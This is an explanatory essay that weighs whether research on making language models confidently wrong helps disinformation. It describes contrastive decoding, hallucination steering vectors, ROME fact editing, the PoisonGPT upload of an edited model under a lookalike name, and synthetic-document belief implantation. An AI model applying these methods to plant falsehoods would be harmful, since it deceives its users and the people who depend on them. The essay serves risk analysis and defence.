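# Does publishing methods that make language models confidently wrong help disinformation?

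## What the methods do and what a disinformation campaign needs

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and all of them sometimes make false statements. Researchers who want to detect or reduce these errors need many examples to study, so some have published induction methods, which are procedures that make a language model produce more false statements than it otherwise would.

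Methods that make a language model wrong can also be used to make one more accurate. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of a large language model (LLM) to be factually weak, then used the copy's mistakes to steer the original away from similar ones. They named this technique induce-then-contrast decoding, and it raised the original's scores on two tests of factual accuracy. They also acknowledged that the work might give hints about "how LLMs could be manipulated to generate fabricated information". Propagandists want fabricated information, but whether the paper helps them depends on what they need and already have.

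The benefit is also uncertain. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined the wider family of techniques in models that handle images as well as text, and found that it does not stop them from describing objects that are not there. That finding does not refute the 2023 result, because it concerns different models and a different kind of error, but it is a reason not to accept every claimed gain in accuracy without checking it.

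General induction raises a model's error rate without controlling which falsehoods it states. Targeted induction makes a model assert one chosen falsehood, such as a wrong birthplace for a particular senator. Propagandists usually want to spread a particular message, and general induction doesn't give them a way to do that.

Most of these methods use fine-tuning or steering. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its answers, so the effect lasts. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while it runs. The weights stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, but the same technique can also make them less truthful.

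### One false sentence, four ways

Suppose that the polling station on Mill Street closes at eight, and consider the claim that it closes at six.

- A volunteer who misread the notice tells a neighbour, "I think Mill Street closes at six." This is an error, a false statement of whatever cause and tone.
- A chatbot with no record of the opening hours answers a voter, "The polling station on Mill Street closes at six." This is a hallucination: fluent model output that is false or unsupported, with no intent to deceive implied.
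- A party worker who read the notice correctly tells a supporter of the other side, "Mill Street closes at six, I'm afraid." This is a lie.
- A consultant posts "Reminder, neighbours: Mill Street closes at six tonight!" from forty accounts that pose as local residents. This is disinformation, false or misleading content that somebody spreads with intent to deceive.

As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fuel on the Fire* (2025) uses the term, a resident who believes the post and passes it on is spreading misinformation, because the resident does not realise that it is wrong. The claim about closing time is the same in each case, but speakers differ in what they believe, what they want the listener to believe, and how far they go to spread it. An induction method supplies false sentences, but not the intent or the forty accounts.

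*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement *S* that differs from one's belief *B*, with the intent that the receiver take *S* as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Accuracy is whether *B* matches the facts, and honesty is whether *S* matches *B*. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

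*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes hallucination from lying with two probabilities. For simple factual questions, the probability of hallucination is 1 − P(truth), and the probability of lying is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where the "intent" is an instruction or incentive in the prompt. The second should be larger because developers tune models to follow instructions. An attacker can already make a model state more falsehoods with a one-sentence instruction.

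### Why "confidently" matters

A model is confidently wrong when it states a falsehood without any sign of doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for such cases, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had. A higher reported hallucination rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean more errors that would fool anyone.

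People rely less on hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment in which people relied on an answer opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on one opening with "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people rely on plain answers, which have no marker of certainty, even more than on emphatic ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra words didn't improve accuracy.

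A hedge protects the reader only if it is attached to a wrong answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people an AI partner's moves in a puzzle. People accepted 78% of the wrong moves when they saw the partner's default messages, and 36% when they saw precise descriptions and hedges that the researchers had placed on wrong moves. Hedges based on the model's own weak estimate of its uncertainty could do more harm than good. These percentages should not be generalized from puzzle moves to news stories, but hedges in news stories probably also need to mark the false claims to protect readers.

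Unmodified models already produce confident errors. Rathi and colleagues asked models from 2024 to express how certain they were of their exam answers. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of a small Llama model's. An operator who gets a hedged draft can delete the hedges or have the model do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an actor tied to Russian state media who told Claude to drop its caveats and present unverified claims as confirmed. Built-in confidence is most useful to an attacker when nobody edits the text before a reader sees it.

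### Marginal uplift and the baseline

Marginal uplift is what an attacker gains from a publication beyond what they could already do without it:

*marginal uplift = results with the publication − results without it*

The second term is the baseline, the attacker's best alternative, which is usually an ordinary model given an instruction. Most disagreements about how dangerous a publication is are about this term. In an invented example, a team of writers produces 20 false articles a day by hand, 400 with an ordinary model, and 410 with a model altered by a published induction method. The method adds only ten articles a day over the ordinary model, though it would appear to add 390 if the baseline were writing by hand. If the altered model's articles stray from the campaign's message, the uplift could be negative.

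*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It considers how much risk an open model adds relative to a stated reference point, such as existing technology or closed models. A model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the facts are on Wikipedia, but one fine-tuned to make sexual images of a specific person adds a good deal, because older tools demanded more skill. The paper's framework also covers existing defences and how easily new ones could be developed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete, including the one on disinformation.

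Anthropic also uses the word "uplift", but to mean how much more harm is done with AI than without it. An operation could score very high on that measure without any help from an induction paper, since its operators would have had the ordinary model anyway.

How much a publication helps also depends on who uses it and what is already public. A state agency with its own engineers might reinvent a method in weeks, so the publication would save it only those weeks. Someone who cannot run a modified model gains nothing from instructions for modifying one. Later papers have less to add than earlier ones. *DHI* (2026) describes a successor to the 2023 technique, so it has to be judged by what it adds to the 2023 paper, which is already public.

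"Results" also needs a definition. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence is a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened anyway, and that figures on narratives, networks and platform activity are only intermediate measures. By that standard, an experiment that counts false answers on a quiz is far from measuring influence, because it can show that a method works on a model but not that it works on people.

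### What an attacker might want

The familiar aim of a disinformation campaign is to mass-produce false articles, posts and comments, which a person or a script then publishes. The operator chooses the claims, so general induction is a poor fit because it produces falsehoods the operator didn't choose. Operators can already do this work well without such methods, since an ordinary model can write to a brief and an editor can fix its mistakes.

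Running a chatbot that deceives its users requires more from the model, because no one edits its answers before users read them. The model has to state the chosen falsehood reliably and without hedging, and maintain it under follow-up questions. An attacker could instead give an ordinary model a standing instruction that users cannot see. Targeted induction would help the attacker somewhat if such instructions often fail, for example because the model contradicts them when a user presses it.

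A typed instruction helps least when the aim is to corrupt a model that other people trust. The people who download or deploy the model write their own instructions, so the falsehood has to be in the weights or in material the model consults, such as planted web pages. Since the attacker can't rely on a typed instruction, a publication on targeted induction could matter more here. But the attacker still has to get other people to use the altered model, and no induction method does that.

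### Where a method could enter an operation

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. The cases Anthropic describes involve planning campaigns, drafting content, creating fake profiles, posting and broadcasting. This work falls roughly into five stages.

| Stage | What it involves | Could an induction method touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing the audience, the message and the timing | No. Planning needs accurate information |
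| Writing | Drafting articles, posts, scripts and replies | Yes, directly |
| Accounts | Building fake profiles, bylines and websites; hiding their origin | Hardly. Invented biographies are text, but an ordinary model can write them |
| Distribution | Posting, amplifying, placing stories with broadcasters | Only where the model is itself the channel, as with a deceptive chatbot or a corrupted model |
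| Audience | People read, believe, repeat or act | Indirectly, if the text lacks the hedges that prompt checking |

When a campaign mass-produces text, the method affects only the writing stage, which ordinary models already make cheap. Using a model that lies more does not bring the campaign more readers.

Investigators often grade how far an operation has travelled on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020. It relies on evidence that outsiders can observe from the moment of posting, and it has six categories:

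1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

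Publishing a large volume of content does not by itself move an operation to a higher category on the scale. Anthropic placed a network of about 70 fake news sites in Category Two, although it had published at least 8,913 articles, because Anthropic found no sign of spread beyond the network's own activity.

The scale measures how far an operation spreads. Investigators infer probable impact from that spread, without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. The scale suits operations that seek a wide audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it is inadequate for individual conversations between people and AI systems, for fake personas that slowly join a community, and for information inside the models. A deceptive chatbot might mislead ten thousand people in separate private conversations, leaving no posts for investigators to trace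 across platforms.

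## Experiments that raise a model's general error rate

Most later papers on general induction follow Zhang and colleagues in using a deliberately inaccurate copy of a model to correct the original, and change only how they weaken the copy.

### Subtracting a deliberately weak copy

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of candidates, giving each a probability. In induce-then-contrast decoding, the original model and an altered copy score the same candidates. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the copy on altered facts, such as a sentence that moves a conference from Bangkok to Singapore, intending it to get more facts wrong while keeping most of the original's abilities. If the copy gives a token a much higher probability than the original does, the token is more likely to be an error, so the method lowers its score.

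Let *p*(*x*) be the original's probability for a candidate word *x*, and *q*(*x*) the weak copy's. The score is

*F*(*x*) = *β* log *p*(*x*) − log *q*(*x*)

where *β* sets how much the original counts. A standard function (softmax) then turns the scores back into probabilities.

On its own, this subtraction would do a lot of damage, because the weak copy still has good grammar and common sense, and the formula penalises those along with the errors. It can even select a word that both models give a very low probability, if the copy's is lower. The method therefore adds a plausibility constraint, which keeps only candidates whose probability under the original model is at least a set fraction, *α*, of the top candidate's.

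Suppose the sentence so far is "The capital of Australia is", with *β* = 1 and *α* = 0.1. The probabilities below are invented. When *β* is 1, subtracting the logarithms amounts to dividing one probability by the other.

| Candidate | Original | Weak copy | Original ÷ weak copy | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 12% |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 75% |
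| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 13% |
| purple | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10.00 | removed |

The original alone would most likely answer "Sydney". The weak copy favours Sydney even more, so subtracting its predictions from the original's changes the answer to Canberra. The constraint rules out "purple", which would otherwise have won, because its probability in the original is far below the cut-off of 0.045. The correction also requires the copy to favour the wrong answer more strongly than the original does. If fine-tuning had made the copy favour Canberra, the same subtraction would have pushed the original further towards Sydney.

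### What the repaired model scored

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They used two benchmarks that measure different things.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a common misconception. In the multiple-choice version, the test software reads the probability that the model gives to each of several prewritten answers, so the model doesn't write anything. The software computes three scores from these probabilities. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the best answer is more probable than every false one. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to correct answers, and MC3 is the share of correct answers that are more probable than every false one.

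FActScore tests a model on text it writes, in this case short biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia entries. A second model splits each biography into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

The researchers tried several weak models as the thing to subtract, with these results on TruthfulQA:

| What they subtracted from Llama2-7B-Chat | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
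|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| The same model with a misleading prompt | 37.87 | 57.77 | 33.94 |
| Llama2-7B before its chat training | 41.79 | 60.44 | 34.38 |
| A smaller model fine-tuned on altered facts | 43.01 | 65.57 | 38.20 |
| A 7B model fine-tuned on altered facts | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |

The gain on FActScore was smaller, from 63.8 to 66.3. Each biography contained about 46 claims, and the number of unsupported claims fell by a little under one per biography. The model gave a biography for only 37.5% of the people before the change and 36.1% after it. General ability barely changed, with the score on MMLU, a broad exam, going from 46.35 to 46.02. Other models gained more on TruthfulQA, and Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 39.09 to 58.53 on MC1.

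The misleading prompt barely raised MC1, but this doesn't show that a model has to be fine-tuned to state falsehoods, because the score describes the original model after the subtraction. A model told to make things up could produce many falsehoods that poorly match the errors the original makes by itself. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a score for the prompted model on its own, or for either of the fine-tuned weak models, so readers can see how much the weak copies helped but not how often they were wrong.

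Two of the least accurate models in the study were made without induction. Llama2-7B before its chat training, which anyone could already download, wrote a biography for every person on the list and scored 23.6 on FActScore. A model that the researchers fine-tuned on *true* biographies responded to 99.5% of the requests and scored 28.7. The researchers' main explanation is that such fine-tuning teaches a model to answer every question, even when it lacks the knowledge. Someone who only wants a model to get more facts wrong therefore doesn't need to train it on altered facts, and others might produce such a model by accident.

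One experiment in the paper does point towards misuse. The researchers reversed the contrast so that it favoured the weak copy's words, and they report that this produced a substantial amount of grammatical but entirely fabricated text. Their one printed example is a biography of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov. In it, he is born in a "village" called Chukotka, which is actually a vast region in Russia's far north-east, and nicknamed "Professor" for his talent at mathematics. They report no scores for the reversed method's accuracy, fluency or credibility. The invented details are fluent and confident, but it is hard to think of a disinformation campaign that would use them.

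### Later ways of weakening the copy

Fine-tuning a second model takes time and computing power, so some later researchers looked for ways to avoid it. In *HICD*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) weakened the original model while it ran. Their method works on attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier word influences the next one. They identified the heads that mattered most for a particular task and made them treat all earlier words alike, so irrelevant words influenced the answer as much as relevant ones. As in the 2023 method, they then subtracted the weakened model's predictions from the original's.

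This helped most on tasks where the answer depends on a passage the model has just read. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short text, the original LLaMA-7B rose from 77.6% to 84.2%. On the harder half of RACE, a school reading test, it rose from 43.4% to 46.7%. Llama2-7B's score for telling accurate summaries from ones with invented content rose from 24.3 to 37.5.

Results on TruthfulQA were mixed. Llama2-7B's MC2 rose from 43.30 to 51.28, but its MC1 fell from 28.51 to 23.99, so the model picked the best answer less often. For LLaMA-7B, Jiang and colleagues got their best TruthfulQA scores by giving the contrast a negative weight, which raised the scores of answers the weakened model favoured instead of lowering them. This should have made the results worse if the weakened model had been reliably wrong about these questions. Dispersing attention apparently changed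 the model's answers without consistently making them false, at least on questions that don't include a passage to read.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with a prompt that tells the model to fabricate information. On LLaMA-7B, the prompt raised MC1 from 23.62 to 28.02, while dispersed attention raised it only to 25.45. The gain from prompting was much larger than Zhang and colleagues saw with a different model, so prompts may not generally be as weak as they were in the 2023 paper. The gains reported in *HICD* probably overstate the method's effect somewhat, because the researchers tuned it separately for each task and reported their best result.

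*DHI* (January 2026) addresses a different shortcoming, which is that a weak copy trained on a fixed set of altered facts tends to repeat the kinds of error it saw and is little use against other kinds. The researchers instead trained their copy on correct answers, but changed the training signal at the words that carry the fact so that the copy would learn to avoid those words. They also stopped later words from drawing on those positions, to keep the rest of the sentence coherent. The paper calls the changed signal a penalty on correct answers, but its printed formula only reduces the reward for them.

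*DHI* reports scores for Llama2-7B-Chat of 41.9 on MC1, 72.6 on MC2, 45.0 on MC3 and 68.1 on FActScore. It presents these as an improvement on the 2023 method on all four measures, but it lists that method's MC1 score as 40.5, while Zhang and colleagues had published 46.32 for the same pairing of models. The newer method is ahead on MC2, MC3 and FActScore, but more than four points behind the published figure on MC1.

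*DHI* also tested induction at increasing strengths. The repaired model improved at first and then got worse, with its average over the three TruthfulQA scores falling from 53.2 to 50.4. The paper attributes the fall to the copy starting to produce implausible or incoherent text. This is a reasonable guess, but it is inferred from the repaired model's scores, and the paper reports no measurement of the copy's writing. If the guess is right, strengthening induction to make the copy more wrong would also make it less believable, and so less useful for propaganda.

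Researchers are moving towards weak models that make more varied errors. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) likewise aims for more diverse errors, and reports better results on four benchmarks. A weak copy that errs in many ways can expose more of the original model's faults, so this field prefers copies whose falsehoods are harder to predict. A disinformation campaign, by contrast, needs consistent falsehoods that support its message.

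### Where the approach stands

By late 2026 induced contrast was one of many ways to correct a model's errors when it answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviewed 116 works on such methods, found in searches up to November 2026. The methods include fetching documents, editing internal activations, checking a finished draft and declining to answer. Huang assigns 23 of the works to the family that adjusts word probabilities, and methods that use deliberately weakened copies are only part of that family.

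Huang's main reservation about weakened copies is that they may have lost ordinary competence with language as well as knowledge of facts. The subtraction relies on the copy differing from the original mainly in its grasp of facts. If the copy also writes worse, the contrast partly rewards good writing, and some of the improvement has nothing to do with truth. The same doubt matters for misuse, because if a weak copy writes badly, its falsehoods are less dangerous than its error rate suggests.

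The benchmarks have problems too. A model can raise its FActScore by leaving out the claims it is least sure of, which gives the reader less information. Huang points to a related method, DoLa, which contrasts a model's final layer with an earlier one. On the version of TruthfulQA where the model writes its own answers, DoLa made the model far more likely to give a substantive answer. This raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

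*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* goes further for models that describe images. The researchers replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same size, and benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. In captioning, they traced most of the gain to the plausibility constraint, which pushes the model towards always choosing its most likely word. That doesn't easily explain the 2023 results, because Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a model that already chose its most likely word every time. But neither they nor *DHI* reports a test with noise, so it's unclear how much of the gain in text models comes from the induced errors.

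### A direction for making things up

Steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, can raise its error rate without fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make up information. The experiments used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

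The procedure starts from the name of a trait and a short description of it. An automated pipeline gets the model to produce some responses that show the trait and some that don't, and records its activations during each. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method, describes a filtering step before the averages are computed. A second model scores every response for the trait and for coherence, and the pipeline discards any that fall short on either. If garbled responses stayed in, the difference between the averages could reflect the garbling instead of the trait.

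When Anthropic's researchers steered with a multiple of the hallucination direction, the model started to make up information, as their sample responses illustrate. This shows that the direction causally affects the model's behaviour. But the direction is averaged over many questions and encodes a general disposition rather than a particular claim, so adding more of it makes the model invent more on whatever subject comes up.

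Anthropic built the vectors for defence and tested several uses. The direction becomes active before the model responds, so a developer could monitor it to see when an invented answer is coming. Subtracting the direction after training from a model that had learned to invent answers reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. Adding it during training worked better. The added direction already pushed the model towards invention, so the model's weights did not have to change that way to fit the training data, and the model behaved well once the researchers removed the direction. Its MMLU score hardly fell.

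The vectors can also flag training data before anyone uses it. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found that examples of a model answering a vague request tend to promote hallucination, a link that a reader would be unlikely to notice. One of their deliberately bad datasets contained wrong answers to mathematics problems, and training on it made the model hallucinate, flatter users and express malice. A propagandist who fine-tunes a model on falsehoods could get similar side effects, and sudden malice would make a model posing as a local resident unconvincing.

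Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of its initial training, and vectors from this early stage still steered the finished chat model. The study covers malice, flattery, rudeness and humour, but not hallucination. If the hallucination vector behaves the same way, later training wouldn't remove it, and anyone with the weights could find it.

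Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the vectors to another defensive use. They wanted to know how often a model gives a bad answer when such answers are rare. Asking the same question thousands of times is slow, so they asked a steered version of the model, which errs much more often, and then corrected for the difference. Each bad answer counts in proportion to how likely the original was to give it:

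estimated rate = average of [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and steered models give answer *x*, and *h* is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, the original model gives a certain false answer once in 10,000 tries and the steered model gives it once in 20. A thousand tries with the original would probably not produce the answer at all, while a thousand with the steered model would produce it about 50 times. Each of those 50 is weighted by *p* ÷ *q*, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.002. Adding the weights and dividing by 1,000 tries gives an estimated rate of 0.0001, which is the original model's rate.

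Angell and colleagues applied this to hallucination and flattery in the same two models, using 20 leading questions for each trait. At every sample size, their estimates were at least as accurate as those from plain repeated sampling, and the advantage was largest where the bad answers were rarest. They counted an answer as a hallucination only if a judge model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both hallucination and coherence. This is the most explicit rule in this line of studies for separating coherent falsehoods from garbled text. However, they used it to decide which answers to count, and their reported results cover the original model's error rate, not how well the steered model writes.

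### Prompts that invite nonsense

Some ways of inducing errors need no access to a model's weights. In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) gave six commercial and open models a short prompt asking them to combine the periodic table and tarot reading into a scientific method of prediction. A control prompt asked them only to compare the two subjects. OpenAI's o3 then rated each response from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation).

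The fusion request drew significantly higher ratings than the control. In the sample responses that Sato discusses, DeepSeek-R1 received a 9, GPT-4o a 7 and o3 itself a 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a 2 or a 3 because it pointed out that science cannot test tarot. A third request combined two subjects that do go together, mathematical tilings and traditional crafts, and drew lower ratings than the control. The high ratings seem to come from the false premise that the fused subjects can form a science, since merely mixing topics did not raise them.

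The evidence is weak. Each model gave three responses to the main request and o3 rated each one five times, so the 15 ratings per model are not independent. The scale also treats speculation as falsehood, and a model that plays along with a whimsical request isn't necessarily misinforming anyone. Sato reports that the fusion responses were less coherent as well as more hallucinated. The user also supplies the false idea, and the model elaborates on it, as any chatbot would if plainly asked to write fiction.

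### A raised error rate and a useful falsehood

None of these papers tested whether a weakened model's text would persuade anyone, and they offer only slightly more evidence on coherence. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the fluency of biographies, and it found little difference, but both sets came from the original model, with and without the repair. Jiang and colleagues likewise measured the quality of summaries from the repaired model. They suggest that dispersed attention makes the induced errors more plausible, but they infer this from how information moves inside the model, not from anyone reading the text. Sato did examine responses that contained the errors and found them less coherent.

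Because of these gaps, the headline figures can't be read as estimates of what an attacker gains. When a paper reports that induction moved a TruthfulQA score by nine points, it means that accuracy improved after the weak copy was subtracted, and the paper usually omits how much accuracy the weak copy itself lost. The gaps aren't a flaw in research on repair, because a weak copy doesn't have to be persuasive to be subtracted.

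Even a precise figure for that loss would measure the wrong thing. An error rate counts every falsehood equally, but a propagandist can use only some of them. Take the consultant with forty accounts, who wants forty posts announcing that the Mill Street polling station closes at six instead of eight. With invented numbers, the options compare like this:

| Model | Posts that say six | Posts with some other wrong time | Posts that say eight |
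|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, told to write "six" | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakened model with a 40% error rate, no instruction | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Of the weakened model's 40 posts, 24 inform voters correctly and 16 are false. Only three of the false posts are useful to the campaign. The other 13 contradict both the campaign and one another, which may lead a reader to check. The consultant could give the weakened model the same instruction as the ordinary one, and it would perhaps follow it. The induction would then add nothing useful, and it may introduce errors in details such as the street name or the election date. Such errors make disinformation less effective, because a false claim is more believable when the details around it are right.

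This research seems to offer almost no additional help with mass-producing posts and articles, and could well make it harder. This is an inference from how the methods work, and a direct test would be more convincing. Researchers could give the same brief to a weakened model and to an ordinary model with an instruction, then ask readers which text they believed. These studies include no such comparison.

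Uncontrolled errors are better suited to a few aims, such as flooding a subject with conflicting accounts until people stop trying to find out what is true. But an ordinary model can write twenty conflicting accounts on request, and an operator can then choose which to post. The weakened model's one advantage is that it produces falsehoods without being asked to, which could matter if the ordinary model refuses. However, the methods that alter a model (fine-tuning, dispersed attention and steering) all require access to its weights, and anyone with that access can already run an open model without a company monitoring their requests.

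Sabotage is a closer fit, since a saboteur couldn't get the same result by typing an instruction. Someone could make an open model less accurate and offer it for download as though it were sound, to mislead its users or damage its developer's reputation. The published methods might save such a person some work, although the fine-tuning on true biographies suggests that making a small model less accurate takes no special technique. Anyone who tested the download with TruthfulQA or FActScore would also have a good chance of noticing a general fall in accuracy, whereas a model that is wrong about only one chosen fact could pass both.

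## Experiments that implant a chosen falsehood

A model implanted with a propagandist's chosen falsehood can state it and stay accurate about everything else, so its users have no particular reason to stop trusting it. Researchers have implanted falsehoods by editing the weights that store a single fact, by training a model on invented documents written as if the falsehood were true, and by planting false text in a model's pretraining data.

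### Editing one stored fact

Model editing began as a way to update models cheaply. A model's knowledge goes out of date, and retraining it to correct one fact is expensive. Editing methods treat a fact as a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, and replace the object:

(*s*, *r*, *o*) → (*s*, *r*, *o*\*)

Someone might use model editing to change a model's answer for who is chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. One widely used method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), picks a layer that works somewhat like a lookup table, where the model's internal pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. ROME then changes that layer's weights so that the pattern retrieves the new answer. The calculation is the same whether the new answer is true or false.

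In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) implanted false claims in five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some claims were about everyday matters, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and others used rare technical terms. The researchers compared ROME, single-layer fine-tuning and "in-context editing", which supplies the false claim in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. They then asked a direct question ("What do vaccines contain?"), a reworded one ("What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?") and one with a synonym ("What do immunizations contain?"). The table gives the percentage of false answers, averaged over the five models.

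| Method | Type of claim | Direct question | Reworded | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Everyday | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| ROME | Technical | 65 | 48 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Everyday | 60 | 45 | 49 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Technical | 51 | 37 | 32 |
| False claim in the prompt | Everyday | 92 | 77 | 85 |
| False claim in the prompt | Technical | 89 | 83 | 53 |

Before any editing, the models gave the chosen false answer at most 12% of the time, so all three methods worked. But the prompt, the attacker's baseline, worked better on average than either change to the weights. Llama3-8b was an exception on everyday claims, where ROME reached 90% on direct questions and the prompt only 76%. Someone who runs the chatbot and writes its instructions would therefore gain little from editing, which is more useful for corrupting a model that other people will download.

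The edits also often failed when the wording changed. Replacing "vaccines" with "immunizations" made ROME's falsehood disappear about half the time, and for technical claims it disappeared in five cases out of six. But falsehoods do spread in some settings. Han, Nebelung and colleagues found that a false claim edited into a medical model carried over into related text (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024).

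Chen and colleagues call editing stealthy because it barely changed Llama3-8b's scores on general tests. After a ROME edit, the model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions went from 62.4% to 61.1%, and its accuracy on a test of logical inference stayed at 85%. But the edits had side effects that those tests don't measure. Using ROME to implant one biased sentence about gender also made the model's answers more biased about race, religion and sexual orientation.

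### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* had already shown in 2023 how an edited model might be passed off as a sound one. The two researchers used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not reveal that the model had been edited. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers publicly admitted what they had done.

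They report that the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1% of the original's on the ToxiGen benchmark. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and would be unlikely to reveal a false statement about the moon landing.

Huynh and Hardouin also identify nobody who deployed the model by mistake or believed its answer. Their example of a school that builds a history chatbot on the wrong download is hypothetical. They concede that the false name is easy to defend against, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real one. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for certifying where models come from, which gave it a commercial reason to stress the danger. They did show that someone with published tools could edit a model and put it on a public site.

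### Training on invented documents

Political falsehoods are often too complex to express as a single subject, relation and object. A false story about a referendum, for example, has to include who won, by how much and what happened next. Synthetic document fine-tuning can implant such stories by training a model on many invented news articles, textbook passages and other texts that all present the claim as fact. This exposes the model to the claim in many contexts and teaches it some of the claim's consequences.

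Anthropic described the technique in April 2025. Later that year, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply it works. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model roughly nine times the size of the largest that Chen and colleagues edited. The claims had four levels of plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
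- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- flagrant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers compared the technique with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, and with the most effective of 20 prompts written to persuade the model. They say a model believes a claim to the extent that it applies the claim in related contexts, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

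The researchers tested how far a claim spread by setting tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. One implanted claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model given this claim to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the document-trained models and the prompted ones generally used the false claims in these tasks, though less so when the falsehoods were flagrant. The documents were all in English, but the falsehoods also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

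AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, which suggests that editing is poorly suited to implanting a detailed political story. The researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits, which the method was not built for, so the result doesn't contradict the high scores Chen and colleagues got on direct questions.

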